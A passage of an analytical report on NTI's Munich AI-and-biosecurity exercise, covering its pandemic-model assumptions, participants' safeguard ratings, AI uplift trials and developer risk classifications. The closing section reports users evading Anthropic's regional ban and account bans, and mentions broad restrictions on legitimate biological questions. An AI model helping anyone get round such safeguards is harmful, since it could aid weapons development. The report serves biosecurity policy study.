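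Some of the hospital assumptions are generous. The model treats each region as a single population, so a ventilator in one country is available to patients in another. The designers partly corrected for this by assuming that one in ten severely ill patients never receives treatment. They also assumed that hospitals could quickly obtain a ventilator for every intensive care bed, and the appendix describes no deduction for patients with other illnesses who need the same machines. The toll also excludes deaths among those other patients. Estimates of excess deaths, which compare all deaths in a pandemic with the number expected in normal years, would include them. Barnsley and colleagues put the toll of Covid-19 at more than 20 million by that measure.

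The assumptions about government restrictions are harder to judge. From day 30, measures such as masks and social distancing reduce the spread of the virus by 40 percent, a figure based on studies of Covid-19. Vaccination starts on day 400. If that is the date of the third move, day 30 falls on about 9 August 2026, and governments would have imposed these measures more than three weeks after the outbreak came to light.

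After that, the model keeps the measures at the same strength for a year in every region, and people don't become more or less careful as deaths rise. Real governments tighten restrictions when hospitals fill up and relax them when cases fall. People might also be much more careful about a disease this deadly than they were about Covid-19, which would lower the toll. On the other hand, poorer countries might be unable to afford a year of restrictions, and people might tire of them.

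### When the vaccine arrives, and how fast

In the model, no vaccine or effective drug is available until day 400. That is not unusually late, since the Covid-19 vaccines that CEPI (2022) examined took between 326 and 706 days from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation.

The date a vaccine becomes available has a large effect on the death toll because the epidemic continues for as long as there is no vaccine. Barnsley and colleagues estimated that starting Covid-19 vaccination after 100 days, 232 days earlier than countries did, would have prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. With more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems as well, the estimate rose to 11.01 million. If governments had used the early vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, it fell to 5.76 million. These figures are for Covid-19, and nobody has published a similar comparison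 for NTI's fictional disease.

The assumed pace of vaccination is much less realistic than the start date. The model allows 4 million doses a day worldwide, which the appendix, citing the website Our World in Data, describes as close to the peak during the Covid-19 pandemic. But Fry and Rapp (2021) used data from the same website in *43.7% of the world's population has received a COVID vaccine* and gave a peak of more than 40 million doses a day, in June 2021. Fortune (2021) reported a rate of about 40.5 million at the start of September. The appendix therefore understates the peak by a factor of about ten.

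| | NTI's model | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of vaccination | Day 400 | Day 332 after publication of the genetic sequence |
| Doses per day | 4 million | More than 40 million at the peak |
| Share of people with at least one dose after a year | About 19 percent | 55.9 percent |

At 4 million doses a day, vaccinating the modelled population of 7.9 billion would take about 5.4 years, until early 2033. At the real peak rate, it would take about six and a half months. The invented vaccine needs only one dose and works perfectly, while most people needed at least two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine.

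The mistake does not affect the figure of 60 million, because the story ends just as vaccination begins, but it would greatly affect any estimate of what happened next. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro, estimated that starting vaccination 30 days earlier and proceeding about 25 percent faster would have prevented around 45 percent of the Covid-19 deaths that occurred after the campaign began.

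The toll is also incomplete, because deaths are still rising when the story ends. Around 7 billion people have not yet caught the virus, and some of those already infected will still die. Severance and colleagues write in their summary that the pandemic "eventually results in" more than 60 million deaths, which sounds like a final count. The final toll in the story would be higher, but NTI has not published one.

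### A scenario's toll and a forecast

Epidemiologists distinguish forecasts from scenarios. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* explains that a forecast describes what its makers expect to happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually with no estimate of how likely those conditions are. Modellers use scenarios to answer what *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* calls "what if?" questions, such as how many lives a new treatment might save.

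NTI's figure belongs in the second group. It means that about 60 million people would have died by day 400 if a virus with these properties spread around the world and governments, hospitals and vaccine makers responded in these ways. The model does not include the probability that a group like KILL-9 would try such an attack or succeed. Multiplying 60 million by a guess at the chance of an attack would not give a sound estimate of expected deaths, because a real attack could involve a different disease and a different response.

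The figure is one possible outcome, not a worst case. At a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the modeller Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London warned that people often lump several kinds of projection together as "forecasts", including the "reasonable worst case", which uses poor but still plausible assumptions. NTI's designers combined pessimistic assumptions, such as the complete lack of immunity, with optimistic ones, such as the quick supply of ventilators. The appendix does not indicate whether the resulting figure is near the middle or the edge of the range of possible outcomes.

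Even careful scenarios tend to go out of date quickly. From December 2020, several American research teams jointly projected the course of Covid-19 for the months ahead. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, their scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants of the virus made important assumptions wrong. Those teams had plenty of data on a real disease, whereas NTI's model covers 57 weeks of an invented one and assumes no new variants and no change in behaviour after the first month.

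People have mistaken an exercise scenario for a prediction before. The scenario in Event 201, a 2019 coronavirus exercise, ended with 65 million deaths, and when Covid-19 appeared, people asked whether the organisers had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) replied that the organisers had made no prediction and had said so at the time, and that the inputs to their model did not match the new virus. Eric Toner, who directed Event 201, later described the model as "relatively crude" in an interview for Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model*, and said that its only purpose was to start a discussion. NTI's model had the similar purpose of giving participants a disaster large enough to take seriously, and a toll of 40 million or 80 million would have done that about as well.

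## What the participants concluded and which safeguards they preferred

Severance and colleagues sort the Munich discussion into six findings:

1. A pandemic like the one in the scenario is plausible, and serious enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and increasing the harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements cannot deal with the threat, but there are many points at which someone could intervene.
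4. The developers of biological AI tools can lead the work of making them safer.
5. The world needs an official international forum on AIxBio risks.
6. Safeguards should not unduly hold back the benefits of these tools.

Participants differed most over how far AI helps an attacker with little training and over which safeguards would work.

### Plausible, but assumed to be unlikely

In the scenario, a group that wants to cause mass death has the skill to attempt it, while biosecurity and public health systems are weak. This combination worried the participants most, and they thought existing security measures and outbreak control methods could not manage these risks together.

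Several participants called the event plausible but also assumed that it was improbable, and the two views are consistent. Counter-terrorism officials often prepare for attacks they consider unlikely because the damage would be so great. But this reasoning doesn't help much in setting a budget, because yearly chances of one in a hundred and one in a million would both count as low but justify very different amounts of spending.

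Participants compared KILL-9 with earlier terrorist groups that had sought biological weapons, and noted that these had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because police or intelligence agencies stopped them. They feared that language models could supply the missing expertise. AI would be less help in avoiding detection, since recruiting people and buying equipment can still attract attention.

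### What AI changes for attackers

The participants agreed that the scientific barriers to making biological weapons are falling. Several expected the largest change to come from connecting language models and biological design tools to automated laboratories, which speed up building and testing. They imagined a user stating a goal and the systems pursuing it with little human oversight. The participants also thought that design tools could increase the maximum possible harm by helping skilled people create agents more dangerous than those found in nature.

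Those who stressed the remaining physical obstacles also pointed to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain in a laboratory and cannot easily write down. The disagreement, which only experiments could settle, is about whether the main difficulty is knowing what to do or obtaining materials and doing the work well. In the first case, AI could help a novice a great deal, while in the second it mainly helps people who already have a laboratory and training.

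The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable in Washington, where more than 50 experts gave a similar account. They thought that language models might enable more people to attempt something dangerous, and that design tools might extend what skilled people can do. Some also warned that biology depends on tacit knowledge and that experiments are unpredictable.

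The Washington group put more weight on the lack of evidence. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers not to assume that impressive answers from an AI system translate into real-world ability, or that today's obstacles will last.

Much of this view is older than the Munich exercise. NTI's *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists, including James Diggans, who later took part in the exercise. It described the same two effects and listed funding, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge as barriers that would remain. The similarity shows that the second finding is a common opinion in a fairly small field and adds no new measurement of what AI can do.

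### Whether AI helps attack or defence more

One participant in Munich argued that AI might help terrorists mainly to attack and states mainly to defend themselves. Terrorist groups usually lack expertise, so a tool that supplies it could greatly increase what they can do and add to the number of potential attackers. States that want biological weapons probably have the necessary scientists already, so they would gain more from using AI to detect outbreaks, identify pathogens, model the spread of disease and develop vaccines.

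One participant said that states usually have the expertise to develop biological weapons and so have less need of AI. Others replied that AI could still make a state's weapons more effective. Because AI is dual use, they saw no feasible way to keep it out of a government's weapons programme except by influencing the government's intentions.

The argument about attack and defence assumes that terrorist groups mainly lack expertise, which the participants who stressed materials and practical skill would probably not accept. It also assumes that states will build the defences that AI makes possible, and poorer states might gain much less than rich ones. Severance and colleagues attribute the argument to one person and do not report whether anyone else agreed.

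### Early action, led by developers

The clearest result of the exercise was that no participant favoured waiting. This settles little about policy, because people who want more research money would reject waiting, as would those who want criminal penalties.

The same participants warned that rushed measures could create a false sense of security, and that blanket restrictions could obstruct useful research without addressing the main dangers. They preferred to focus safeguards on the most critical steps towards a weapon and to design each one for a particular kind of attacker, since states, skilled groups and unskilled groups pose different problems. They also wanted to learn from regulation in other fields. One participant suggested cryptocurrency, where financial institutions have experience of tracking digital assets and preventing illicit transactions.

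Participants saw opportunities to intervene at every stage, from the first idea for a weapon to its use. They considered the step from digital design to physical material especially important. Checks at that point could cover equipment, supplies and access to laboratories as well as synthetic DNA. But many legitimate biotechnology companies lack the money to detect attempts at misuse, and participants feared the problem would grow.

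The participants broadly agreed that the developers of biological AI tools should take the lead in setting norms and building in safeguards, because developers understand their own tools much better than regulators. They took as their model the DNA industry's voluntary screening, which also helps protect companies from lawsuits, penalties and a ruined reputation.

The comparison is limited because a DNA company sends a physical product to a paying customer, whereas a university group that publishes free software may have no record of its users and much less to lose. Interest among developers also varies. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, found that many developers and users of design tools knew little about the biosecurity risks. The Munich group gave the leading role to a community that had no representative in the discussion, so the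 exercise provides no evidence that this community would accept it. Participants also worried that AI might advance faster than scientists could agree on norms and enforce them.

### An international forum without a new treaty

The participants wanted a forum where governments, scientists and companies could regularly discuss AIxBio risks. They suggested that it could analyse particular threats, forecast the most worrying scenarios and develop shared standards for responsible work. It could also discuss "red lines", levels of AI capability chosen in advance that would trigger immediate intervention. In 2021, NTI had proposed similar triggers for outbreaks.

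The participants were reluctant to create a new treaty regime, mainly because they believed that formal institutions move too slowly. They also feared overburdening existing bodies that lack the expertise to follow AI. They preferred to make specific improvements to existing arrangements and to borrow methods from banking and cybersecurity, where the rules have to change quickly. They also wanted experts to review any safeguards continually.

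A forum can begin with whoever is willing to join, but it cannot compel anyone. It would be of little use against a government that had decided to use AI in a secret weapons programme, a possibility the participants discussed. It would mainly help governments and developers that already want to reduce the risk agree on what to do.

Specialists at a workshop that NTI and the research organisation RAND held in Paris on 11 February 2025, two days before the exercise, also wanted adaptable rules. According to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), they called for AI and biosecurity specialists to share information better, and for technical safeguards such as access controls. They also recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs of danger, with an agreed response to each. This is close to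 the red lines proposed in Munich, but it also implies a criticism of exercises built around a single dramatic story.

### How the six safeguards compared

Severance and colleagues report in words how the participants judged the six safeguards on the fictional commission's list.

| Safeguard | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly | Most favoured |
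| Incentives | Promising, especially within countries | Not reported | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening | Medium to high | Medium | Not reported | Most saw value in it, with reservations |
| Codes of conduct and other norms | Doubtful against determined attackers | Relatively easy | Not reported | Debated |
| Punitive measures | Disputed | Doubtful internationally, better nationally | Not reported | Most divisive |
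| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | Potentially high | Least favoured |

The published account covers all three criteria only for managed access and data controls. It reports a clear conclusion only on data controls, which "most" participants wanted to reject or to explore in very limited contexts. If all fourteen expressed a view, "most" means at least eight. The account gives no vote counts, so the top and bottom of the table are more reliable than the order in between.

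The six safeguards compared were all measures against the misuse of design tools, so DNA synthesis screening was not among them. The comparison therefore provides no evidence on whether managed access would do more good than better checks on DNA orders. Participants at the Washington roundtable thought safeguards outside the AI models, such as DNA synthesis screening, were the most actionable. They favoured several layers of defence because any one layer might fail.

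#### Managed access

Managed access appealed to the participants because it would restrict the most powerful tools and leave most others alone. A low-risk tool might require only simple registration. Users of a high-risk tool would have to show who they are, where they work, what qualifications they have and what project the tool is for.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI published after the exercise, explains managed access more fully. It proposes four risk levels. Developers would release tools at the lowest level openly, and users of all other tools would have to meet some test of legitimacy. The strictness of the test would also depend on the kind of access. Checks would be lighter for people who use a tool through an online service than for those who download the whole model, because an online service lets the developer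 keep control of the tool and monitor its use.

Some developers already manage access to their models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, and lets researchers with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Carter and Butchello also point to databases of human genomes, whose users generally have to meet strict criteria. These examples help explain why the Munich group considered managed access feasible.

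A well-run access system might also reduce the conflict with academic openness. Participants suggested that scientists value open software largely because it is easy to obtain, test and maintain, and that such a system could offer the same advantages. This is plausible for many users, but less so for researchers who want to modify a tool extensively.

Participants rated the system favourably on the condition that developers implement it properly. Several insisted on fair access for researchers of all backgrounds and regions. A system that relied on famous universities to vouch for people could exclude a capable scientist at a small institute in a poor country. Participants also wanted the scientific community to help design the system and to see how it made decisions, since researchers would otherwise have little reason to trust it.

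NTI, which hosted the exercise, was already promoting managed access. Carter and colleagues recommended pilot projects for it in November 2024, three months before the exercise, and Jaime Yassif co-wrote both that paper and the report on the exercise. The participants were free to reject the idea and had good reasons for supporting it, but their support is weaker evidence for managed access than it would be if they had arrived at the idea without a prepared list.

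#### Incentives and built-in screening

Incentives include research grants, tax relief and faster regulatory approval for organisations that adopt good safeguards. Participants liked them because they encourage responsible behaviour without forbidding research. Many thought they would work best at the national level, where governments have direct influence over universities and companies. For example, a funding agency could require grant recipients to follow biosecurity norms.

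A terrorist group with its own money would be indifferent to incentives. They would work indirectly, by persuading legitimate developers to adopt other safeguards, such as managed access. It therefore makes more sense to treat incentives and managed access as complementary than to ask which is better.

In built-in screening, a design tool checks its own results for signs of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It can then withhold a result or refer it to a person for review. This check would happen before anyone orders DNA, so it could add protection beyond the checks that DNA companies make.

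Most participants saw value in built-in screening, but several considered the technology immature, and one said current tools "aren't very good". That explains why the group rated screening's potential effectiveness higher than its feasibility. The effectiveness rating seems to describe what a well-developed system might achieve rather than what the tools available at the time could do.

#### Norms and penalties

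Codes of conduct and other voluntary standards would be relatively easy to introduce, but participants doubted that they would stop a determined attacker. Several warned that such standards could become "security theater", visible activity that does not reduce the danger.

This is consistent with the strong support for norms under the fourth finding, because the two judgements concern different people. A code of conduct can persuade a careful scientist to assess a new tool before releasing it, and a profession can put pressure on members who don't. Neither would stop someone who intends to commit mass murder. Norms are therefore useful mainly for getting developers to adopt safeguards that also work against people who ignore norms.

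Participants disagreed most sharply about punitive measures, such as prosecution, economic sanctions and export controls, which could apply to individuals, organisations or states. Supporters argued that penalties deter misuse. Sceptics questioned whether countries would agree on how to enforce them, and some thought they might work only at the national level, where governments have clear authority.

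How well penalties deter depends on whom they threaten. KILL-9 wants to cause a catastrophe and expects to survive it, so the threat of prison would probably not change its plans. A company that might lose its business through carelessness is much easier to deter, and participants had cited fear of legal liability as a reason for the DNA industry's caution. Severance and colleagues do not report whether the group discussed penalties for negligence separately from penalties for attacks.

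#### Controls on training data

Participants disagreed about whether restricting sensitive training data would prevent harmful results in the long run. They consistently rated the feasibility of such restrictions as low because many public databases already hold vast amounts of biological data. Several also feared that restrictions would obstruct medical research that depends on large datasets.

These objections do not quite fit the proposal. Severance and colleagues define data controls as applying to data that are not yet public or that scientists have yet to produce, and they acknowledge that participants said little about either. Participants argued mainly against trying to withdraw information that is already available, which is much harder. The participants' low rating is therefore poor evidence about controls on new data.

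A related idea is for developers to leave data on pathogens out of a model's training. Many of the experts whom Carter and colleagues had interviewed in 2024 doubted that this would reliably limit what a design tool can do, and some feared that it would make useful tools worse. The resulting NTI paper still recommended a framework for managing access to newly generated data, so NTI was more open to data controls than the Munich participants were.

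Support for controls on new data has since become more visible. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for pathogen data and argues that such controls may be among the most effective measures available. It cites an international group of more than 100 researchers who endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference. Euronews (2026) reported that the researchers behind an open letter on the subject were concerned about a small subset of new biological data.

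In an article in early 2026, Jaime Yassif, who had signed the 2025 statement, supported managed access to new data. She agreed with the Munich participants that removing existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health. But she argued that most of the data for future biological models do not exist yet, so there is still time to decide who should have access to them. She acknowledged that how much data such controls would have to cover is still an open question.

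#### What numerical estimates can add

People can choose the same word, such as "moderate" or "high", and still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* instead asked 46 experts and 22 people with good forecasting records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

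The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent for the year. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI models had stronger protection against misuse and the law required DNA companies to check their customers and orders.

These figures are also opinions, and they concern language models, whereas the Munich ratings concern biological design tools. But they show how much the experts expected particular safeguards to help, and forecasts can be checked against later events, unlike a rating of "moderately to highly effective". For instance, most of the forecasters had not expected AI to match a top team of virologists on one test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

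### The authors' four recommendations

The recommendations come from Severance and colleagues, not from the participants. The first is that governments, industry and philanthropists should fund a research programme on safeguards for AIxBio, covering managed access, built-in screening, incentives and ways to hold people accountable. Researchers would also regularly test whether existing safeguards still work and look for developments likely to change the field within two to five years. To encourage the work, governments could offer grants, tax credits and preference in public contracts, or commit in advance to buying successful products.

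They next propose that more countries set up institutes for AI safety and security, with biological risks as part of their mission. Ten countries and the European Union made commitments on such institutes at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The institutes would organise the research programme and test safeguards that companies propose. Independent tests would give companies credible support for their safety claims and help governments decide whether voluntary standards are enough. None of the six findings mentions these institutes, so this recommendation comes more from the authors than from the recorded discussion.

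They also want international partners to develop and spread good practice through a global platform, and suggest more support for NTI's AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page includes a 2025 appeal by more than 35 experts for governments, industry, scientists and funders to act on these risks. The forum already brings together the kinds of people the participants had in mind, but the participants had asked for an official forum. Because NTI is a private organisation, its forum would need much more government involvement to become one.

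The last recommendation, to use AI for defence, follows from the participants' insistence on preserving its benefits. AI could help detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and treatments, plan the delivery of medical supplies and find signs of a weapons programme in purchases or financial transactions. Severance and colleagues argue that faster medical countermeasures could also deter attacks, because a weapon is less attractive if its victims can soon get protection. This would probably deter a government with a strategic aim more than a group like KILL-9, which might be satisfied with the deaths before a vaccine arrived.

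Most of these ideas were already in NTI's 2023 report. It called for an international "AI-Bio Forum", more agile national oversight, research on safeguards and the use of AI in pandemic preparedness. It also urged governments to require DNA synthesis screening by law. The 2025 recommendations do not repeat that proposal, although the participants had praised the industry's screening and stressed the importance of the step from digital design to physical material.

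## What AI systems could do in biology by late 2026

When the Munich participants met in February 2025, there was little experimental evidence on how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Much more has appeared since, covering what biological design tools can produce, whether chatbots make people more capable, and attempts at misuse. A result in one of these areas does not settle the others. For example, design tools could become very powerful while chatbots remained of little help to a beginner in a laboratory, and people might try to misuse a chatbot that could not help them.

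### Viruses designed by AI

In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported in *Science* that they had used AI to write complete virus genomes. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The AI models produced nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked (Kovac, *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, 2026). The working viruses could kill bacteria, including strains resistant to the natural virus the researchers used as a template. The researchers hope that mixtures of such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

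Kovac calls the two models large language models, but they were trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, not ordinary text. NTI's term for such models is biological design tools. Designing a whole genome is much harder than designing one gene because the genes affect each other, and a single mistake can stop the virus from working.

Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* (2026) that the researchers posted a first version of the result in September 2025, seven months after the Munich exercise and almost a year before it made the news. Anyone can download the model, and other researchers have already adapted it for different purposes.

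The bacteriophage work shows that a model can write a working genome for a simple virus, which lends some support to the fear in Munich of agents more dangerous than natural ones. It does not show that a model can design a virus to have a chosen effect on people. The new viruses are more than 90 percent similar to known ones. About 95 percent of the designs failed, and the researchers had to test them in a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

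The researchers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised this precaution but said it was unclear how well it would work once other people adapted the models. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, told Pappas that scientists should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. Allison Berke of RAND said that researchers do not know how a model's training data affect what it can do, or how quickly early signs of design ability would develop into full ability.

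Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke wrote the 2026 proposal for five levels of protection for pathogen data, so three of these four experts already favoured restrictions. Berke's point about uncertainty also applies to that proposal, because it is hard to decide which data to protect if nobody knows which data give a model a dangerous ability.

The distinction between design tools and general AI systems may also be becoming less clear. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, which tested whether general systems can re-create specialised tools whose developers have kept some details private.

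### Trials of whether chatbots help people

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from AI. To measure it, researchers need to give the same work to two similar groups, one with AI and one without. Testing a chatbot on its own cannot measure uplift, because people can already learn a great deal from search engines, videos and textbooks.

Four recent studies made this kind of comparison. One is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. Scale Labs, the research arm of an AI data company, worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers on a trial of computer-based work. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights studied written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, as reported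 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Type of work | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts with AI | Internet only | Written laboratory plans | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
| Scale Labs | Non-experts with AI, from science and humanities backgrounds | Internet only | Computer-based biology | 4.16 times as accurate |
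| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with AI; 527 teams in the whole study | Web search only | Written attack plans | No confirmed material uplift in biology |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with AI and the internet | 76 novices with the internet only | Physical laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 percent without |

The ratios in the table measure different things. AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the corresponding ratio of success rates. For instance, if 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the success rate. The Scale Labs figure, from the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares accuracy across eight sets of tasks. In that trial, non-experts with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests.

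AI therefore helped a lot with some desk work, and much less in the laboratory. The Amazon study only partly fits this pattern. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Their strict criteria, set in advance, required an improvement to be both statistically reliable and large enough to matter. Their participants also planned a whole attack, while AISI's planned laboratory work. Either difference could explain why the results differed from AISI's, as could the choice of AI models. An earlier RAND trial, using models from summer 2023, also found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans.

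### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial to test novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and all had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to represent skills that concern biosecurity specialists.

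Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which suggests but does not establish that AI helped modestly.

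During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Many readers took the result as confirmation that practical skill is the main barrier, as several Munich participants had argued. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of it to the models' advice. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, compared the novices' conversations with the models against laboratory notebooks and found that the advice was often wrong, so some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill began with the AI. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

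This weakens the trial as evidence about current AI. Better advice should help somewhat, but only a new trial could show how much, because people who avoid one mistake may fail later for another reason. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find greater uplift.

AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory work with the help of AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It does not say how many would have succeeded without AI, as a few people did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Heavier users could also have succeeded more often because they were more determined, and so both asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between AI use and success in one task and found no clear relationship.

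### Why a good test score is not success in a laboratory

AI models had overtaken human experts on written biology questions by 2025. AISI gave models more than 280 difficult, open-ended questions on which people with PhDs scored about 38 percent. By 2025, the best models scored roughly 61 percent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists in early 2025 on practical questions in their own specialities.

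A written question gives the model most of the information it needs, and the task ends when the model answers. In a laboratory, someone has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the AI to help, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. A beginner may fail at any of these steps even if the AI can give the right answer.

Laboratory work also involves many stages that depend on each other. If a person had a 90 percent chance of completing each of ten stages, the chance of completing all ten would be only about 35 percent. A test that scores each answer separately can therefore make a long project look much easier than it is. Raising the chance at each stage to 97 percent would raise the overall chance to about 74 percent. This calculation is simplified, since people can repeat a failed stage, but a modest gain in a short trial might still become important over a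 long project.

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and turned off the models' safety filters, so they did not measure how hard it would be to obtain equipment, avoid attention or get past a chatbot's refusals. These conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants worked alone for a fixed number of hours, whereas a terrorist group could pool its skills and keep trying. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who worked on the trial, says it is not yet clear whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

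All four studies tested non-experts, while KILL-9 has trained scientists, and this gap matters more for judging NTI's scenario. A trial with experts would be much harder to design, and GovAI recommends that researchers start developing one now. Weak results with students do not show that AI would be of little use to experts, who can ask better questions and spot mistakes, though experts might also gain less because they already know more.

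The most recent tests have the same limitation, since they examine models and not the people using them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable but finds no distinct jump in biological abilities over earlier models. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would come up with new threats. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), they found it weak at this and said it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in new ways.

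That is some evidence that a chatbot could not invent a weapon for someone without specialist knowledge. But two experts cannot try everything, and the test did not cover carrying out a plan. A separate test measured how much laboratory work the model could do by itself in a simulation, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be a cause for concern.

### How developers classify the risk

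The leading developers have their own scales for dangerous abilities, and they apply stronger safeguards to models that reach a certain level. OpenAI's "High" level in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. The laboratory trial was still under way, and its results came out seven months later. GovAI says careful long-term trials do not fit commercial release schedules, so companies usually have to decide without them.

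OpenAI's next level is "Critical". GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach it in September 2026, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the model that rating for cybersecurity, not for biology.

Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. These included measures to stop the model from helping with certain work related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, too, described this as a precaution.

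Anthropic has since become concerned about experts as well as novices. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it says that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer says this about its current models. On its newest models, especially Claude Fable 5, it has therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions, including some that have legitimate uses.

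A company gives a model one of these classifications when it is no longer confident that the model is safe without extra protection. The classification is not evidence that the model has helped anyone make a weapon. Each company also sets its own levels and judges whether its models have reached them, so OpenAI's "High" rating and Anthropic's Level 3 are not on a common scale.

### Anthropic's five cases

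In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, as far as it knew, no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. All five cases involved working scientists, of whom Anthropic said, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The users had got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain regions. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and withheld the names, institutions, countries and biological details.

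One case began when Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. The company banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

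In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help limited and mostly clerical. Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, drafted an entire grant application on a different group of viruses in about an hour. The user was one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller.

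The remaining two researchers worked in state-supported programmes on molecules that can serve as medicines or poisons. Anthropic's filters interfered little because the company had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. One of the two told Claude to keep its descriptions vague in official progress reports, which could be a sign of a weapons programme or of ordinary secrecy about unpublished research.

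Some reactions went further than Anthropic did. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic had described the research as dual use and had not claimed that it was meant for weapons. Because the details were withheld, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

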